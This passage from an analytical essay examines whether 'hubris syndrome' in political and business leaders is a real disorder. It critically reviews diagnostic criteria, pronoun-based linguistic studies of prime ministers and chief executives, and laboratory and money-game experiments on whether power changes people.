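Owen partly accepts this view. When he asked a friend in banking why nobody had warned of the 2008 crash, the friend said that anyone who did would have lost his job. Owen also thinks that hubristic leaders are easier to spot in politics than in business. Politicians want re-election and are often cautious, so a reckless one stands out, whereas a reckless chief executive is harder to notice among colleagues who are all taking risks. An assessor should therefore compare a business leader with others in the same industry as well as with his younger self.

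Circumstance and changed personality predict different things. If the job alone produces the behaviour, most people who hold it should behave that way soon after they start. Owen and Davidson expect the behaviour only in some leaders, often after years in power. But the job also changes over time. A prime minister in her eleventh year has lost many of the colleagues who once argued with her, so she might act more arrogantly even if her personality hasn't changed.

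### Whether the change is an illness

Freedman and Tourish give reasons to doubt that a leader's personality has changed. Other critics suppose that it has, but object to calling the change an illness. In *The Psychopathology of Power*, Ghaemi, Liapis and Owen (2016) separate the question of whether the change happens, and what causes it, from the question of whether it is common and distinct enough to count as a disorder of its own. Comparing leaders before and after they gain power could answer the first question, but it would not settle the second, because that depends partly on what psychiatrists want a diagnosis to do.

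The psychiatrist Simon Wessely raised the classic objection in a 2006 commentary on Owen's first article about the syndrome, warning against applying pejorative terms to people whose behaviour is difficult, dangerous or merely different. He also wondered whether the more telling insights came from Owen the doctor or Owen the politician. For example, someone who thinks the invasion of Iraq was wrong may describe Blair's certainty about it as a loss of contact with reality, making a political disagreement look like a medical finding. Checklist words such as "excessive" and "messianic" make this easier, because a rater has to disapprove of the leader's conduct before applying them. One safeguard would be to ask whether a supporter of the policy would reach the same diagnosis.

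Gerald Russell had more sympathy for Owen. He had introduced bulimia nervosa as a new condition in 1979, and the official classifications later adopted it. He called Wessely's warning fair, but thought psychiatrists could usefully describe a disturbance without implying that the person was severely ill. He wanted to replace the list of fourteen symptoms, none of which is essential, with a broader judgement of whether someone in power was behaving dysfunctionally and making unwise, risky decisions that harmed the people they represented. He thought the deterioration might be an excessive reaction to events such as a threatened war, and that the leader's earlier personality would influence its form.

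Russell thought that adjustment disorder, a recognised and usually temporary reaction to stress, had much merit as a model. It would explain remission but fits the onset less well, because DSM-IV requires the disorder to begin within three months of the stress, and Thatcher had been prime minister for nine years. Russell also insisted that assessors keep their judgement detached from the content of the politics. Doing so would answer Wessely, but it is difficult when they have to decide whether a policy is "unwise".

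Owen replied that this was the kind of informed criticism he needed, and that he was conscious of his "insufficient psychiatric experience and knowledge". He neither defended his list against Russell's version nor gave it up. He put most weight on contempt for others. He also proposed that lying to Parliament or to a court is often a sign of hubris, because a person who takes such a risk no longer appreciates the danger of being found out. Lying is a poor sign of hubris, however, because people without hubris also lie to courts when the truth would ruin them.

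*The hubris syndrome: is it necessarily pathological?* (2011), a letter that followed this exchange, suggests that the syndrome may simply be a human response that occurs when certain personalities experience power and high status. It might even have been a necessary qualification for tyrants throughout history, and have become a handicap only in democracies. The letter recommends studying autocrats, who can indulge their hubris most freely. The full syndrome may well be clearest in them, but they seldom retire, so researchers would lose most of their chances to observe remission. Researchers would also lose many honest witnesses, because few people can safely describe an autocrat who is still in power.

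Richard Smith, a former editor of the medical journal *BMJ*, thinks that doctors define diseases arbitrarily and according to fashion. In *Should hubris be a disease?* (2013), he therefore asked only whether doctors could prevent, screen for or treat hubris. He doubted they could, so he would not call it a disease. He thought Thatcher's inability to step down was a symptom of hubris but did not amount to "the full disease". Selten also argues from practical consequences but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he expects that official recognition would encourage countries to take preventive measures. Smith and Selten disagree mainly about whether prevention can work, but a country can limit its leaders' terms without any diagnosis.

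### The five tests of a diagnosis

In 1970, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze published five tests that psychiatrists use as a standard way to judge whether a proposed diagnosis is valid. Selten applies them to hubris syndrome, and the scores in the last column follow from his assessment.

| Test | What it requires | Selten's assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | A clear picture of the condition and who gets it | Owen and Davidson's description is very good, but some criteria mix several symptoms | Partly met |
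| Laboratory study | Measurable signs, including psychological ones | Studies of leaders' speech have found promising differences | Early evidence |
| Exclusion of other disorders | Limits that keep out patients with something else | This is the most important challenge, above all for narcissism | Not met |
| Follow-up | Evidence that patients share a similar course | He knows of no systematic study | Not met |
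| Family study | Evidence that the condition runs in families | Such studies are not very useful, because great power usually comes to only one member of a family | Hardly applicable |

Robins and Guze developed the method while studying schizophrenia. They concluded from follow-up and family studies that patients who recovered had a different illness from those who did not. Follow-up and family studies are the two tests for which hubris syndrome has almost no evidence.

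The gap in follow-up matters most, because remission is a prediction that researchers could check. Selten has only anecdotes, which suggest that a lack of self-criticism often persists. Owen's own examples conflict. In 2010 he thought that George W. Bush's hubris had appeared to abate in retirement, but that Blair seemed as carried away three years after leaving office as he had been in it.

Selten is probably right that nobody will learn much by looking for hubris syndrome in the relatives of prime ministers. He considers studying royal families, in which many members hold power, but rejects the idea because royals see power as a natural event rather than an achievement. A family history could still help rule out other illnesses. Bipolar disorder runs strongly in families, so a leader whose parent and sister both had it would be a doubtful case of hubris syndrome.

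Selten concludes that the syndrome warrants further study and consideration for the official classifications. There is a good case for further study but a much weaker one for inclusion, because nobody has yet shown that clinicians can distinguish the syndrome from narcissism.

### Diagnosing people whom nobody has examined

Nearly everything known about hubris syndrome comes from studying leaders whom the researchers never interviewed, and psychiatry has a bad history of diagnosing people this way. In 1964 an American magazine, *Fact*, asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. More than a thousand said he was not, although they had never examined him. He sued the magazine and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which forbids its members to give a professional opinion on a public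 figure without an examination and the person's consent.

The retired psychiatrist Theodore Dalrymple, in *Psychiatry and the Presidency*, accuses a group of American colleagues of repeating the mistake with Donald Trump. They had warned that impeachment might drive Trump into a full psychosis and so endanger the world. Dalrymple answers that, if they believed this, they should have asked Congress to stop the impeachment. He also raises the case of Winston Churchill, whom one of them believed to have had recurrent severe depression. If psychiatric illness is enough to disqualify a leader, it would have disqualified Churchill. If it is not enough, excluding a leader also requires a political judgement, which psychiatrists have no special authority to make. This argument does not depend on Churchill having had the illness, and Dalrymple does not think he did.

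Owen (2016), in *Hubris Syndrome and Hubris trait*, defends comment by doctors who are not treating the leader. He quotes John Adams, later the second American president, who wrote in 1765 that the people have an indisputable right to know "the character and conduct of their leaders". Owen infers that physicians and psychiatrists, like philosophers and playwrights, must be free to offer informed comment. This is a good argument for describing what a leader does but a much weaker one for offering a diagnosis, because readers will assume that a doctor who names a disorder has the kind of evidence that comes from examining a patient.

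A leader's own doctors do have that evidence, but they owe the patient confidentiality. Mo Mowlam was Northern Ireland secretary under Blair. Her doctor later said that he had felt unable to reveal her brain tumour, even though she had lied to Blair about it. Owen has suggested appointing a second, official doctor to report to the public. This might work for a tumour, which a scan can detect, but no scan or blood test detects hubris syndrome.

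Libel law also makes it harder to diagnose living leaders publicly. Selten names none in his paper, to avoid possible claims. A diagnosis made only after a leader's death can help historians but comes too late to protect anyone from the leader. People who work with a leader can act sooner if they don't seek a diagnosis. A board can establish without a psychiatrist that its chief executive consulted six colleagues before a major decision in his first year and none in his ninth.

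## Looking for the change in a leader's speech

Outsiders seldom see records of whom a leader consults, and hardly any leader agrees to psychological testing. But parliaments and broadcasters keep years of transcripts, so researchers can compare how the same leader spoke early and late in a career. Peter Garrard, a neurologist who led the best-known study of this kind, said in Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013) that people can influence their choice of words to some extent but mostly do not. A change in personality might therefore show in a leader's speech without the leader noticing.

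### Thatcher, Blair and Major

*Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, 2014) analysed transcripts of Prime Minister's Questions, a regular session in the House of Commons. It compared Thatcher and Blair, whom Owen and Davidson had judged to have the syndrome, with John Major, who held office between them and whom Owen and Davidson had not counted as a case. Owen was one of the four authors, so the study is not an independent check on his judgements.

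The researchers reasoned that four of the fourteen symptoms should affect a leader's choice of words: the royal "we" or third person, excessive confidence, exaggerated self-belief, and feeling answerable to God or history. Recklessness might also make speech less predictable. To test that, they used Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess a speaker's next word from how often they use each word:

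H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is word i's share of all the words in the speech, and the result is in bits. A speaker who used only four words, equally often, would score 2 bits. If one word made up 70% of the speech and the others 10% each, the score would be about 1.36 bits, because a listener could usually guess the next word.

To find words that became commoner or rarer, the researchers correlated the relative frequency of words and phrases with time in office. A correlation near +1 means a steady rise, and one near −1 a steady fall. They also used keyness, which measures how far a word's frequency in one body of text departs from what one would expect if the word were equally common in another. Suppose a prime minister says "we" 30 times in 10,000 words and a comparison speaker says it 10 times in 10,000. With equal use, one would expect 20 from each. A common keyness statistic, log-likelihood,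 then gives:

2 × (30 ln(30/20) + 10 ln(10/20)) ≈ 10.5

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so this would be a clear difference.

Entropy rose and fell in the speech of all three prime ministers. For Thatcher and Blair, consistent rises coincided with periods that the researchers considered hubristic, including the end of Thatcher's premiership and Blair's run-up to the invasion of Iraq. But in those periods MPs were also asking about new and divisive subjects, which would widen almost anyone's vocabulary.

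"I", "me" and "sure" were among the words whose use rose most steadily during Blair's time in office. Thatcher and Blair both used "we shall" and "duties" less over time, but Major did not. (The press release that Medical Xpress carried wrongly states that "we shall" became more frequent.) The rise in "sure" fits excessive confidence well, but it is hard to see why someone growing more certain would say "we shall" less. Some of these trends may be due to chance, since researchers who test 1,000 words against time should expect about 50 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold even if no word's use is really changing.

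Later researchers took up the finding on the we-to-I ratio, which measures how often a speaker uses first-person plural words relative to first-person singular ones. Garrard and colleagues compared the keyness of "we" with that of "I" and found that the ratio was higher throughout the premierships of Thatcher and Blair than at any point in Major's. This shows that the leaders differed from one another, but not that any of them changed. If Blair's ratio was already high in his first months, before power could have affected him, it may reflect how he or his party talked. His growing use of "I" makes the result even harder to interpret, because it would lower his ratio unless his use of "we" rose at least as fast.

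The timing also fits poorly in Thatcher's case, where Owen and Davidson place the onset in 1988. *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2013), the Maudsley Philosophy Group's summary of the study, reports that her hubris first emerged during the celebrations after the Falklands victory in 1982 and then subsided, possibly because of Whitelaw's influence. In *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, Magyari, Pléh and Forgács add that her use of "we" relative to "I" peaked in the year of her re-election. She was re-elected in 1983 and 1987, both before the proposed onset.

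### Four Hungarian prime ministers

Magyari and her colleagues looked for the same marker in Hungarian, a very different language. They analyzed 454 replies and short interventions in parliament by the four men who led Hungary between 1998 and 2018, choosing these types of speech because speakers were unlikely to have prepared them. Hungarian speakers usually drop the subject pronoun because the verb ending already shows who is acting, so the researchers counted verb endings as well as pronouns.

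| Prime minister and term | First-person pronouns | Share that were "we" | First-person verb endings | Share that were "we" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 57 | 42% | 379 | 32% |
| Péter Medgyessy, 2002–2004 | 58 | 31% | 436 | 32% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 26 | 23% | 210 | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 84 | 54% | 317 | 45% |
| Gordon Bajnai, 2009–2010 | 42 | 38% | 228 | 36% |
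| Viktor Orbán, 2010–2014 | 203 | 57% | 875 | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán, 2014–2018 | 229 | 54% | 954 | 40% |

Orbán's we-to-I ratio, the share of "we" divided by the share of "I", rose from 0.72 (42/58) in his first term to 1.33 (57/43) in his second. He went from about seven uses of "we" for every ten of "I" to about thirteen.

Some of the counts are tiny. Gyurcsány's 23% comes from 26 pronouns in 15 speeches, so he said "we" about six times. If he had said "we" instead of "I" four more times, the figure would have been 38%. The researchers' statistical model allows for such uneven samples. For Gyurcsány and Orbán together, its estimates imply that the odds of "we" over "I" roughly tripled between their first and second terms, though the data are compatible with the odds having been multiplied by anything from about 1.4 to 6. The verb endings, which are far more numerous, imply that the odds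 about doubled, so the rise is probably real.

The evidence that Orbán stands out from the others is less clear. His pronoun use in his second term differed significantly only from Medgyessy's, and not at all from Gyurcsány's. He used more "we" endings than Medgyessy and Bajnai, but his lead over Gyurcsány became significant only after the researchers removed some speeches that fitted their model badly.

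Orbán also spent eight years in opposition between his first and second terms, so the study's main comparison cannot show whether his speech changed in office, in opposition or on his return. If hubris fades with the loss of power, those years should have reduced it. Gyurcsány is a better test of change in office because his two terms were consecutive. But he had been prime minister for less than two years when he won the 2006 election. A few months later, a leaked recording in which he admitted lying to voters set off riots, and he spent much of his second term fighting to stay in office. His use of "we" rose while his authority was collapsing, which one would not expect if success and power were driving the change.

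Magyari and her colleagues had predicted that Orbán's ratio would hold steady after 2010, and his pronouns fit this prediction. His "we" endings fell from 46% to 40%, just short of a statistically significant change, although he had won another two-thirds majority in 2014.

### Chief executives

Most studies of business leaders have compared people already considered hubristic with people who were not. For *Linguistic Markers of CEO Hubris* (2019), Akstinaite, Robinson and Sadler-Smith searched academic articles and the press for chief executives described as hubristic. They kept five who appeared in both searches, were native English speakers and had given enough interviews: Steve Jobs, Howard Schultz, Elon Musk, Jamie Dimon and Travis Kalanick. Their non-hubristic group was five people who appeared in at least two of four rankings of admired or successful leaders: Jeff Bezos, Mark Parker,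 Robert Iger, Michael Bloomberg and John Chambers. Nobody applied Owen and Davidson's criteria to any of the ten.

A word-counting program then measured the share of words in each man's interviews that fell into each of 73 categories, such as pronouns or words about money. The researchers treated a category as a possible marker of hubris if the hubristic group's average was higher than those of both the other executives and the general population, or lower than both, however small the difference. The hubristic group had the highest or lowest average in 46 categories, fewer than the roughly 49 expected if the three averages fell in random order.

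As a check, the researchers replaced each hubristic executive in turn with Donald Trump. The word "we", a tone of certainty and a tentative tone all remained on their list of strong markers. They used interviews only from each man's last full year in charge, or the latest full year if he was still in post, so they could not tell whether anyone had changed.

Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022), in *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, used the same ten executives to train five machine-learning algorithms to distinguish the two groups. With 17 of the word categories, the algorithms were 10% to 50% accurate, no better than chance. The researchers then removed the categories that differed least between the groups, including "we", until five remained, and accuracy rose to between 50% and 80%. But they had chosen the five using all ten speakers, including those they then tested,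 so some improvement was more or less guaranteed. Even 80% means eight speakers out of ten. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in eighteen attempts, and they tried five algorithms.

In a second experiment, the algorithms used the words themselves, 40,976 in total and 1,645 of them distinct. After the researchers selected the most useful words, accuracy was between 63% and 85%. If the algorithms had classified each of the ten speakers as a whole, every score would be a multiple of 10%, so they must have classified shorter passages. The researchers do not report keeping each man's passages together in either the training set or the test set. If they split them, an algorithm could succeed by recognising a speaker, such as Steve Jobs, rather than hubris. The most useful words included "creative", "million" and "money", which may reflect the men's businesses more than their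 personalities.

The labels may also make the method circular. Journalists and academics form their opinions of a chief executive partly from interviews, so a model trained on interviews may learn which ways of talking lead people to call someone hubristic. That would not show that the speaker has become reckless or stopped taking advice. The researchers accept that the proper test is on speakers the model has never seen, but say they had too little data to run it.

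Annual letters to shareholders let researchers follow one person's language over time. Niamh Brennan and John Conroy, whose work appears in Marginal Revolution's *New markers of political and managerial hubris* (2013), studied a European bank chief's letters over his eight years in power and found that signs of hubris became more pronounced the longer he served. This is the right kind of comparison, but the bank was expanding very fast in those years, and the researchers knew that it had gone on to make massive losses. Staff also usually help draft such letters. Russell Craig and Joel Amernic reported mixed but promising results from speeches by BP's John Browne in *Exploring Signs of Hubris in CEO Language*. When they turned to letters signed by Browne and two other executives alleged to be hubristic, they found a style that seemed distinctive, but later found that it was common in chief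 executives' letters generally.

### Whether "we" or "I" is the warning sign

Management researchers have long treated a leader's use of "I" as a bad sign. This conflicts with treating a high we-to-I ratio as a mark of hubris, because saying "I" more often lowers the ratio. According to the French business school emlyon, Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick used "I" in 2007 as one of four indicators of narcissism in chief executives. Another was how prominently the executive's photograph appeared in the annual report.

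Magyari and her colleagues hope that pronouns could help separate hubris from narcissism. They cite evidence that narcissists say "you" more often, but not "we". The studies of hubris do not support such a clear division. Blair's use of "I" rose steadily, and the 2019 comparison of chief executives listed "you" as a strong marker of hubris and "I" as a weak one.

A study published in August 2026 made the direction of the change even less certain. *Linguistic Markers of Destructive Leadership* (Sadler-Smith, Cojuharenco and colleagues, 2026) compared Donald Trump's speeches in the 2024 presidential campaign with Kamala Harris's, and speeches by Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos with those of Omar Ishrak of Medtronic. Trump and Holmes, whom the researchers classed as destructive, referred to themselves more than to any "we". Sadler-Smith and Akstinaite worked on both this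 study and the one that reported "we" as a strong marker of hubris. The findings are compatible, because destructive leadership is a broader category than hubris. But an assessor who counts a rise in either "I" or "we" as a warning will nearly always find one.

Counting how often a leader says "I" can mislead. Brown and James (2025), in *The Self-Magnification of British Leaders*, quote a 1967 passage in which Harold Wilson said "I" seven times in a few lines while explaining that he could not tell Labour councillors what to do. They therefore searched prime ministers' party conference speeches from 1946 to 2024 for claims to have personally decided policy, such as "I chose" or "I decided". Sealey and Bates (2016), in *Prime Ministerial self-reported actions in Prime Minister's Questions 1979-2010*, likewise classified the verbs that four prime ministers used after "I".

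On Brown and James's measure, the largest jump came with Major, whom Garrard and colleagues used as their example of a leader without hubris syndrome. He made more personal claims than Thatcher and only slightly fewer than Blair. Liz Truss scored highest, but she gave her only conference speech as prime minister about a month after taking office, too soon for long-held power to have changed her. Blair's first conference speech, five months into his premiership, was already more self-referential than those of any earlier post-war prime minister.

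A better method would start with people who have been assessed independently of their speech. *Measuring CEO Meanness* (Smulowitz, 2026) describes a project that uses such assessments of 210 chief executives. It trains a model on the executives' answers to financial analysts, because executives cannot easily anticipate the analysts' questions. An earlier project used the same approach for broad personality traits. Its predicted scores correlated with the observed scores at 0.62 to 0.67, which means they accounted for about 40% of the variation between people. Researchers could use the same design to study hubris, although hubris is a different trait from meanness.

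### Other reasons for saying "we"

"We" can mean a party, a government or a whole country. *Power through 'Us'*, a study of Australian election speeches, shows how to separate these uses. Two people read every speech and noted which group each "we" referred to. They agreed on 85% of the main classifications in a sample of nine speeches. For hubris, the change to look for would be from "we in the Cabinet" to a "we" that treats the nation as an extension of the speaker. Magyari and her colleagues quote Orbán saying "we, the Hungarians of the 21st century" in May 2010, but they did not classify the rest of his uses. The Australian study also found that candidates who said "we" more often tended to win, so some leaders with high ratios may have had them before they gained power.

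Coalition government is a poor explanation for Orbán's growing use of "we". He would have had more reason to speak for coalition partners in his first term, when he depended on two smaller parties, than after 2010, when his own alliance had a two-thirds majority.

The majority itself is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A leader with a huge, loyal party can say "we" and be believed, but one whose party is in revolt may only be able to say "I". Major had a majority of 21 after the 1992 election and faced open rebellion over Europe. Brown and James quote him telling critics that the treaty they attacked was not "the one I negotiated", and they think he spoke like this partly because he had to answer his own side. This could explain much of the gap between his ratio and Blair's. It is a weaker explanation for Thatcher's first term, when her majority was only a little over 40 and her Cabinet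 was divided. Orbán's case cannot settle the matter, because his majority both gave him more reason to say "we" and removed much of the constraint on him.

Crisis can raise the ratio too. *Comparing the language style of heads of state*, a study of the US, UK and two other countries during the pandemic, treats frequent "we" as a sign of communal feeling, not arrogance. War probably has a similar effect. If Thatcher's language changed after the Falklands and then changed back, the end of the crisis would explain the reversal without Whitelaw's influence.

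Advisers can also change a leader's pronouns. In August 1981 Thatcher's policy chief, John Hoskyns, and two colleagues sent her a blunt memorandum on her leadership, telling her to say "we" and not "I" when she spoke of the government's achievements. She was furious, but Brown and James think she sometimes took the advice too far, and they give the announcement about her grandchild as the most famous example. A rise in her use of "we" during the 1980s might therefore be partly due to her advisers. Prepared speeches are especially open to this influence, though officials also brief a prime minister before Questions.

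Public language changes over the decades regardless of who is in office. UT Austin's *Trump's simple confident language has strong historical roots* (2019) describes a trend towards more confident and less analytical presidential language that goes back almost a century. A trend this slow would explain little of the change within one premiership, but it matters a good deal when researchers compare a leader from the 1950s with one today.

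### What an assessor can infer from a rise

An assessor should decide in advance which words to count and whether they expect each to become more or less frequent, then compare the leader's speech with their earlier speech in the same setting. Counting the same words in senior colleagues' speech over the same years also helps. If the colleagues' use of "we" rose as much as the leader's, the cause is probably the party's fortunes or a shared line from the press office. If the rise is confined to the leader, appears across different subjects and outlasts any crisis, it is reasonable evidence that the leader now talks differently about themselves and the people they lead.

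A change in a leader's pronoun use is not evidence of recklessness or contempt for advice, because nobody has yet shown that these traits rise and fall with pronoun use in leaders assessed independently. It also can't show that power caused the change. If few leaders change, even a fairly accurate test would mislead. Suppose one leader in ten has changed, and the test correctly classifies 80% of those who have changed and 80% of those who have not. Among 100 leaders, it would flag 8 of the 10 who had changed and 18 of the 90 who had not, so more than two-thirds of the leaders it flagged would not have changed.

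A flat pronoun ratio is not reassuring either, because a leader can stop listening to colleagues without using pronouns any differently. If the ratio rises and the ordinary explanations don't account for it, the assessor has good reason to ask for the minutes of the leader's meetings. The date of the rise suggests roughly where to start reading.

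## Testing whether power itself causes the change

Transcripts and minutes can show that a leader has changed, but not that power caused it. Comparing leaders with everyone else doesn't help much, because the people who win power may have been different from the start. If 10% of ambitious politicians were hubristic, and each of them was three times as likely as any other to reach the top, a quarter of leaders would be hubristic even if power changed nobody.

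Overskeid (2016), in *Power and Autistic Traits*, offers a selection account of this kind, arguing that autistic traits, often too mild for a diagnosis, help people gain and keep power. One of his examples is Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister from 1957 to 1963. Macmillan's biographers describe a lonely child, unpopular at school, who grew up to lecture his colleagues and not listen to them. If they are right, his failure to listen may have had little to do with his office. But much of Overskeid's evidence about the powerful comes from experiments that made ordinary volunteers feel powerful for a few minutes. If those volunteers became more self-centred, a feeling of power changed them, which is evidence against a pure selection account.

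The cleanest way to test whether power changes people, or whether certain kinds of people gain power, is to assign it at random, because the groups with and without power should then differ beforehand only by chance. Researchers can do this with students but not with prime ministers. They can also study elections so close that luck more or less decided the winner, or measure people before and after a promotion and compare them with similar people who were never promoted. The promotion method is weaker because whatever won someone the promotion may also be causing the change.

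### Remembering power in the laboratory

In most experiments on power, participants recall past experiences instead of being given any actual power. One group writes about a time when they had power over somebody, and another writes about a time when somebody had power over them. Adam Galinsky and colleagues used this recall task in 2006 to test whether power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view.

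In the first experiment, participants drew a capital E on their own foreheads. An E that looks right to the person drawing it is backwards to anyone facing them. About 33% of the high-power group drew it that way, against 12% of the low-power group. In another experiment, 42 students read about a diner who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended, and then emailed the friend that it was "marvelous". Students who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that the friend would notice the sarcasm, even though the friend knew nothing about the bad meal. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen high-power student would give a more self-centred answer than a randomly chosen low-power student about 71% of the time.

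This result did not replicate. Many Labs 3, a project that reran several well-known experiments at 20 universities and online, gave the restaurant story to 2,969 people and found a gap of 0.03 standard deviations, which reduces the 71% to 51%. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication. The pooled gap is about 0.04 when each experiment is weighted by its precision, because the replication has so many more participants that the original hardly affects the result.

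The forehead experiment has also replicated poorly. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran a version online with American and British participants. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means no effect. In the original, the odds of drawing a self-centred E were about 3.6 times as high in the high-power group. An effect that large falls well outside the interval, whichever group they used as the baseline.

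Galinsky and others have defended the recall task. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, argue that its effects depend on how easily people recall the memory, which would explain why some replications fail. Many Labs 3 found no larger effect among people who wrote longer accounts, though length is only a rough guide to ease. Dividing participants by ease of recall could also reintroduce the selection that the experiment was designed to exclude, because people who easily remember having power have probably had more of it.

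Another exchange followed a replication that compared power over others with freedom from other people's power. In *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers conclude that the new results largely support theirs. They attribute a weak result on stereotyping to an unreliable measure, and a null result on readiness to act to changed instructions. Such explanations are sometimes correct, but an effect that disappears when the instructions change is unlikely to explain changes in a prime minister over nine years.

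Related findings have also replicated poorly. Two experiments had reported that feeling powerful made people substantially better at golf and darts, but *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* concluded that power may have little to no effect on motor performance. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Eva Ranehill and colleagues found in 2015 that people who held expansive "power poses" reported feeling more powerful but took no more risks and showed no hormonal changes. Tobore's 2023 review, *On power and its corrupting effects*, still lists higher testosterone and lower cortisol among the effects of posing.

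Contempt for advice is one of the fourteen symptoms, and in 2012 Leigh Tost and colleagues published four experiments on how power affects people's use of advice. Participants made estimates, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. Those who felt little power gave more weight to experts than to novices. Those who felt powerful discounted both about equally, partly because they were more confident and partly because they saw the expert as a competitor. When the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative, they paid more attention to the expert again. This looks a lot like the behaviour that Owen and Davidson describe, but some of the evidence comes from inducing only a feeling of power, and it needs the kind of large replication that the restaurant story received.

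In *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014), Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi tested whether power affects motor resonance. When someone watches another person act, motor resonance is the activity in some of the brain networks they would use to perform the action themselves. The researchers randomly assigned people to write about having power, being under someone else's power, or the previous day, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*. Everyone then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how strongly the motor cortex responded. The response was weaker in the high-power group than in the low-power group.

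*Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, a later series of experiments, tested a related behaviour, the unintentional copying of hand movements, and found that power made no difference. In the fifth experiment, the high-power group reacted more slowly to every cue, and the researchers suggest that these participants may have paid less attention or cared less about doing well. The same could be true of Hogeveen and colleagues' participants, since someone bored by a film of a rubber ball may respond to it less without having lost any empathy.

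An editorial, *How Do Motivational States Influence Motor Resonance?*, cites a supporting finding that Instagram users with more followers than accounts they follow showed less resonance than users with fewer. This is a correlation between two kinds of people, so selection could explain it. Even if the 2014 result is right, a slightly weaker motor response is very different from despising one's colleagues.

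These failures count against the recall task at least as much as against the idea it was meant to test. A student who spends five minutes remembering a summer job as a supervisor has no power over anyone in the room. Participants may also guess from the task what the researchers expect and act accordingly.

### Real power over other people's money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided both problems by giving students control over real money. They randomly chose 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland as leaders and gave each leader either one follower or three. The followers sat in the same room, but they were anonymous and could not object.

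By default, a leader earned 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to raise each follower by 20, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. Half the leaders also had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and the followers lost 180 in total. The researchers counted the last two choices as corrupt because the leader gained but the group as a whole lost points. They varied leaders' power through the number of followers and the number of options.

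Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019) used the same game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows the share of leaders who made a selfish choice in each version of the game, and the share expected if they had chosen at random.

| Version of the game | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues | Blind choice |
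|---|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% | 33% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% | 33% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% | 50% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% | 50% |

The extra option raised selfishness in both experiments, but the extra followers raised it only in the first. Among Giurge and colleagues' leaders, 39% of those with one follower and 36% of those with three chose selfishly. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 13, which excludes the increase of about 20 points that Bendahan and colleagues found.

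The number of followers is an awkward measure of power because it also changes how much each follower loses. The total harm stays the same, so a leader with one follower takes 60 points from that person, while a leader with three takes 20 from each. Some students with three followers may have been more willing to take the money because nobody would lose very much.

The extra option has a similar problem, which is easiest to see in the formula that Bendahan and colleagues use to describe a leader's choice. In slightly simplified notation, the leader's satisfaction is:

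U = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

Here L is the money the leader starts with, x is how much they take, l is what they gain from each unit taken, and n is the most that the group's norms allow. The term c(p) is the psychological discomfort that a leader with power p feels for each unit taken beyond the norm. The leader feels no guilt about taking up to n, but takes more only if l is greater than c(p). Bendahan and colleagues express the claim that power changes people by assuming that c(p) falls as power rises, so a powerful leader feels less discomfort about the same act.

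The game cannot confirm that assumption, because a leader whose conscience never changes could behave the same way. If any breach of the norm makes her feel enough guilt to outweigh a gain of up to 100 points, however much power she has, she will refuse 50 points and accept 150. Giurge and colleagues' figures fit this reading fairly well. A quarter of leaders with three options took the 50 points. Among those with four options, 29% took the 50 and another 22% took the 150, so nearly all of the increase in norm-breaking came from people choosing the larger sum.

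Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing for change, because it followed 168 leaders through fifteen rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% endorsed the selfish option, and everyone saw this result. Each leader began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 leaders chosen at random received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the fourth, very selfish option.

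Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness in the poll, 47% of those with unchanged power never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. For leaders whose power grew, the estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they gained followers, which could be chance, and then to 39% when they gained the new option. For leaders with unchanged power, it stayed at around 14% throughout, so time in charge alone made no difference.

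This is good causal evidence that people given more scope to enrich themselves will use it, even against a standard they endorsed an hour or so earlier. It is much weaker evidence that power changes personality. Again the biggest jump came with the biggest bribe, worth about three dollars a round. The researchers also never took power away, so they could not see whether the leaders would return to their earlier behaviour, as Owen and Davidson would expect.

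Giurge and colleagues measured something closer to character. After learning their role but before dividing the money, leaders worked through three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain a fatal overdose, and rated which considerations mattered. Leaders with three followers put about half a standard deviation less weight on principles of justice and the common good than leaders with one. The dilemmas had nothing to do with the game, so power seemed to affect the leaders' moral reasoning outside the setting where they held it. But the leaders with three followers did not then take more money. The evidence that weaker moral reasoning led to selfish choices came from an analysis the researchers devised after seeing their results, and they call it suggestive.

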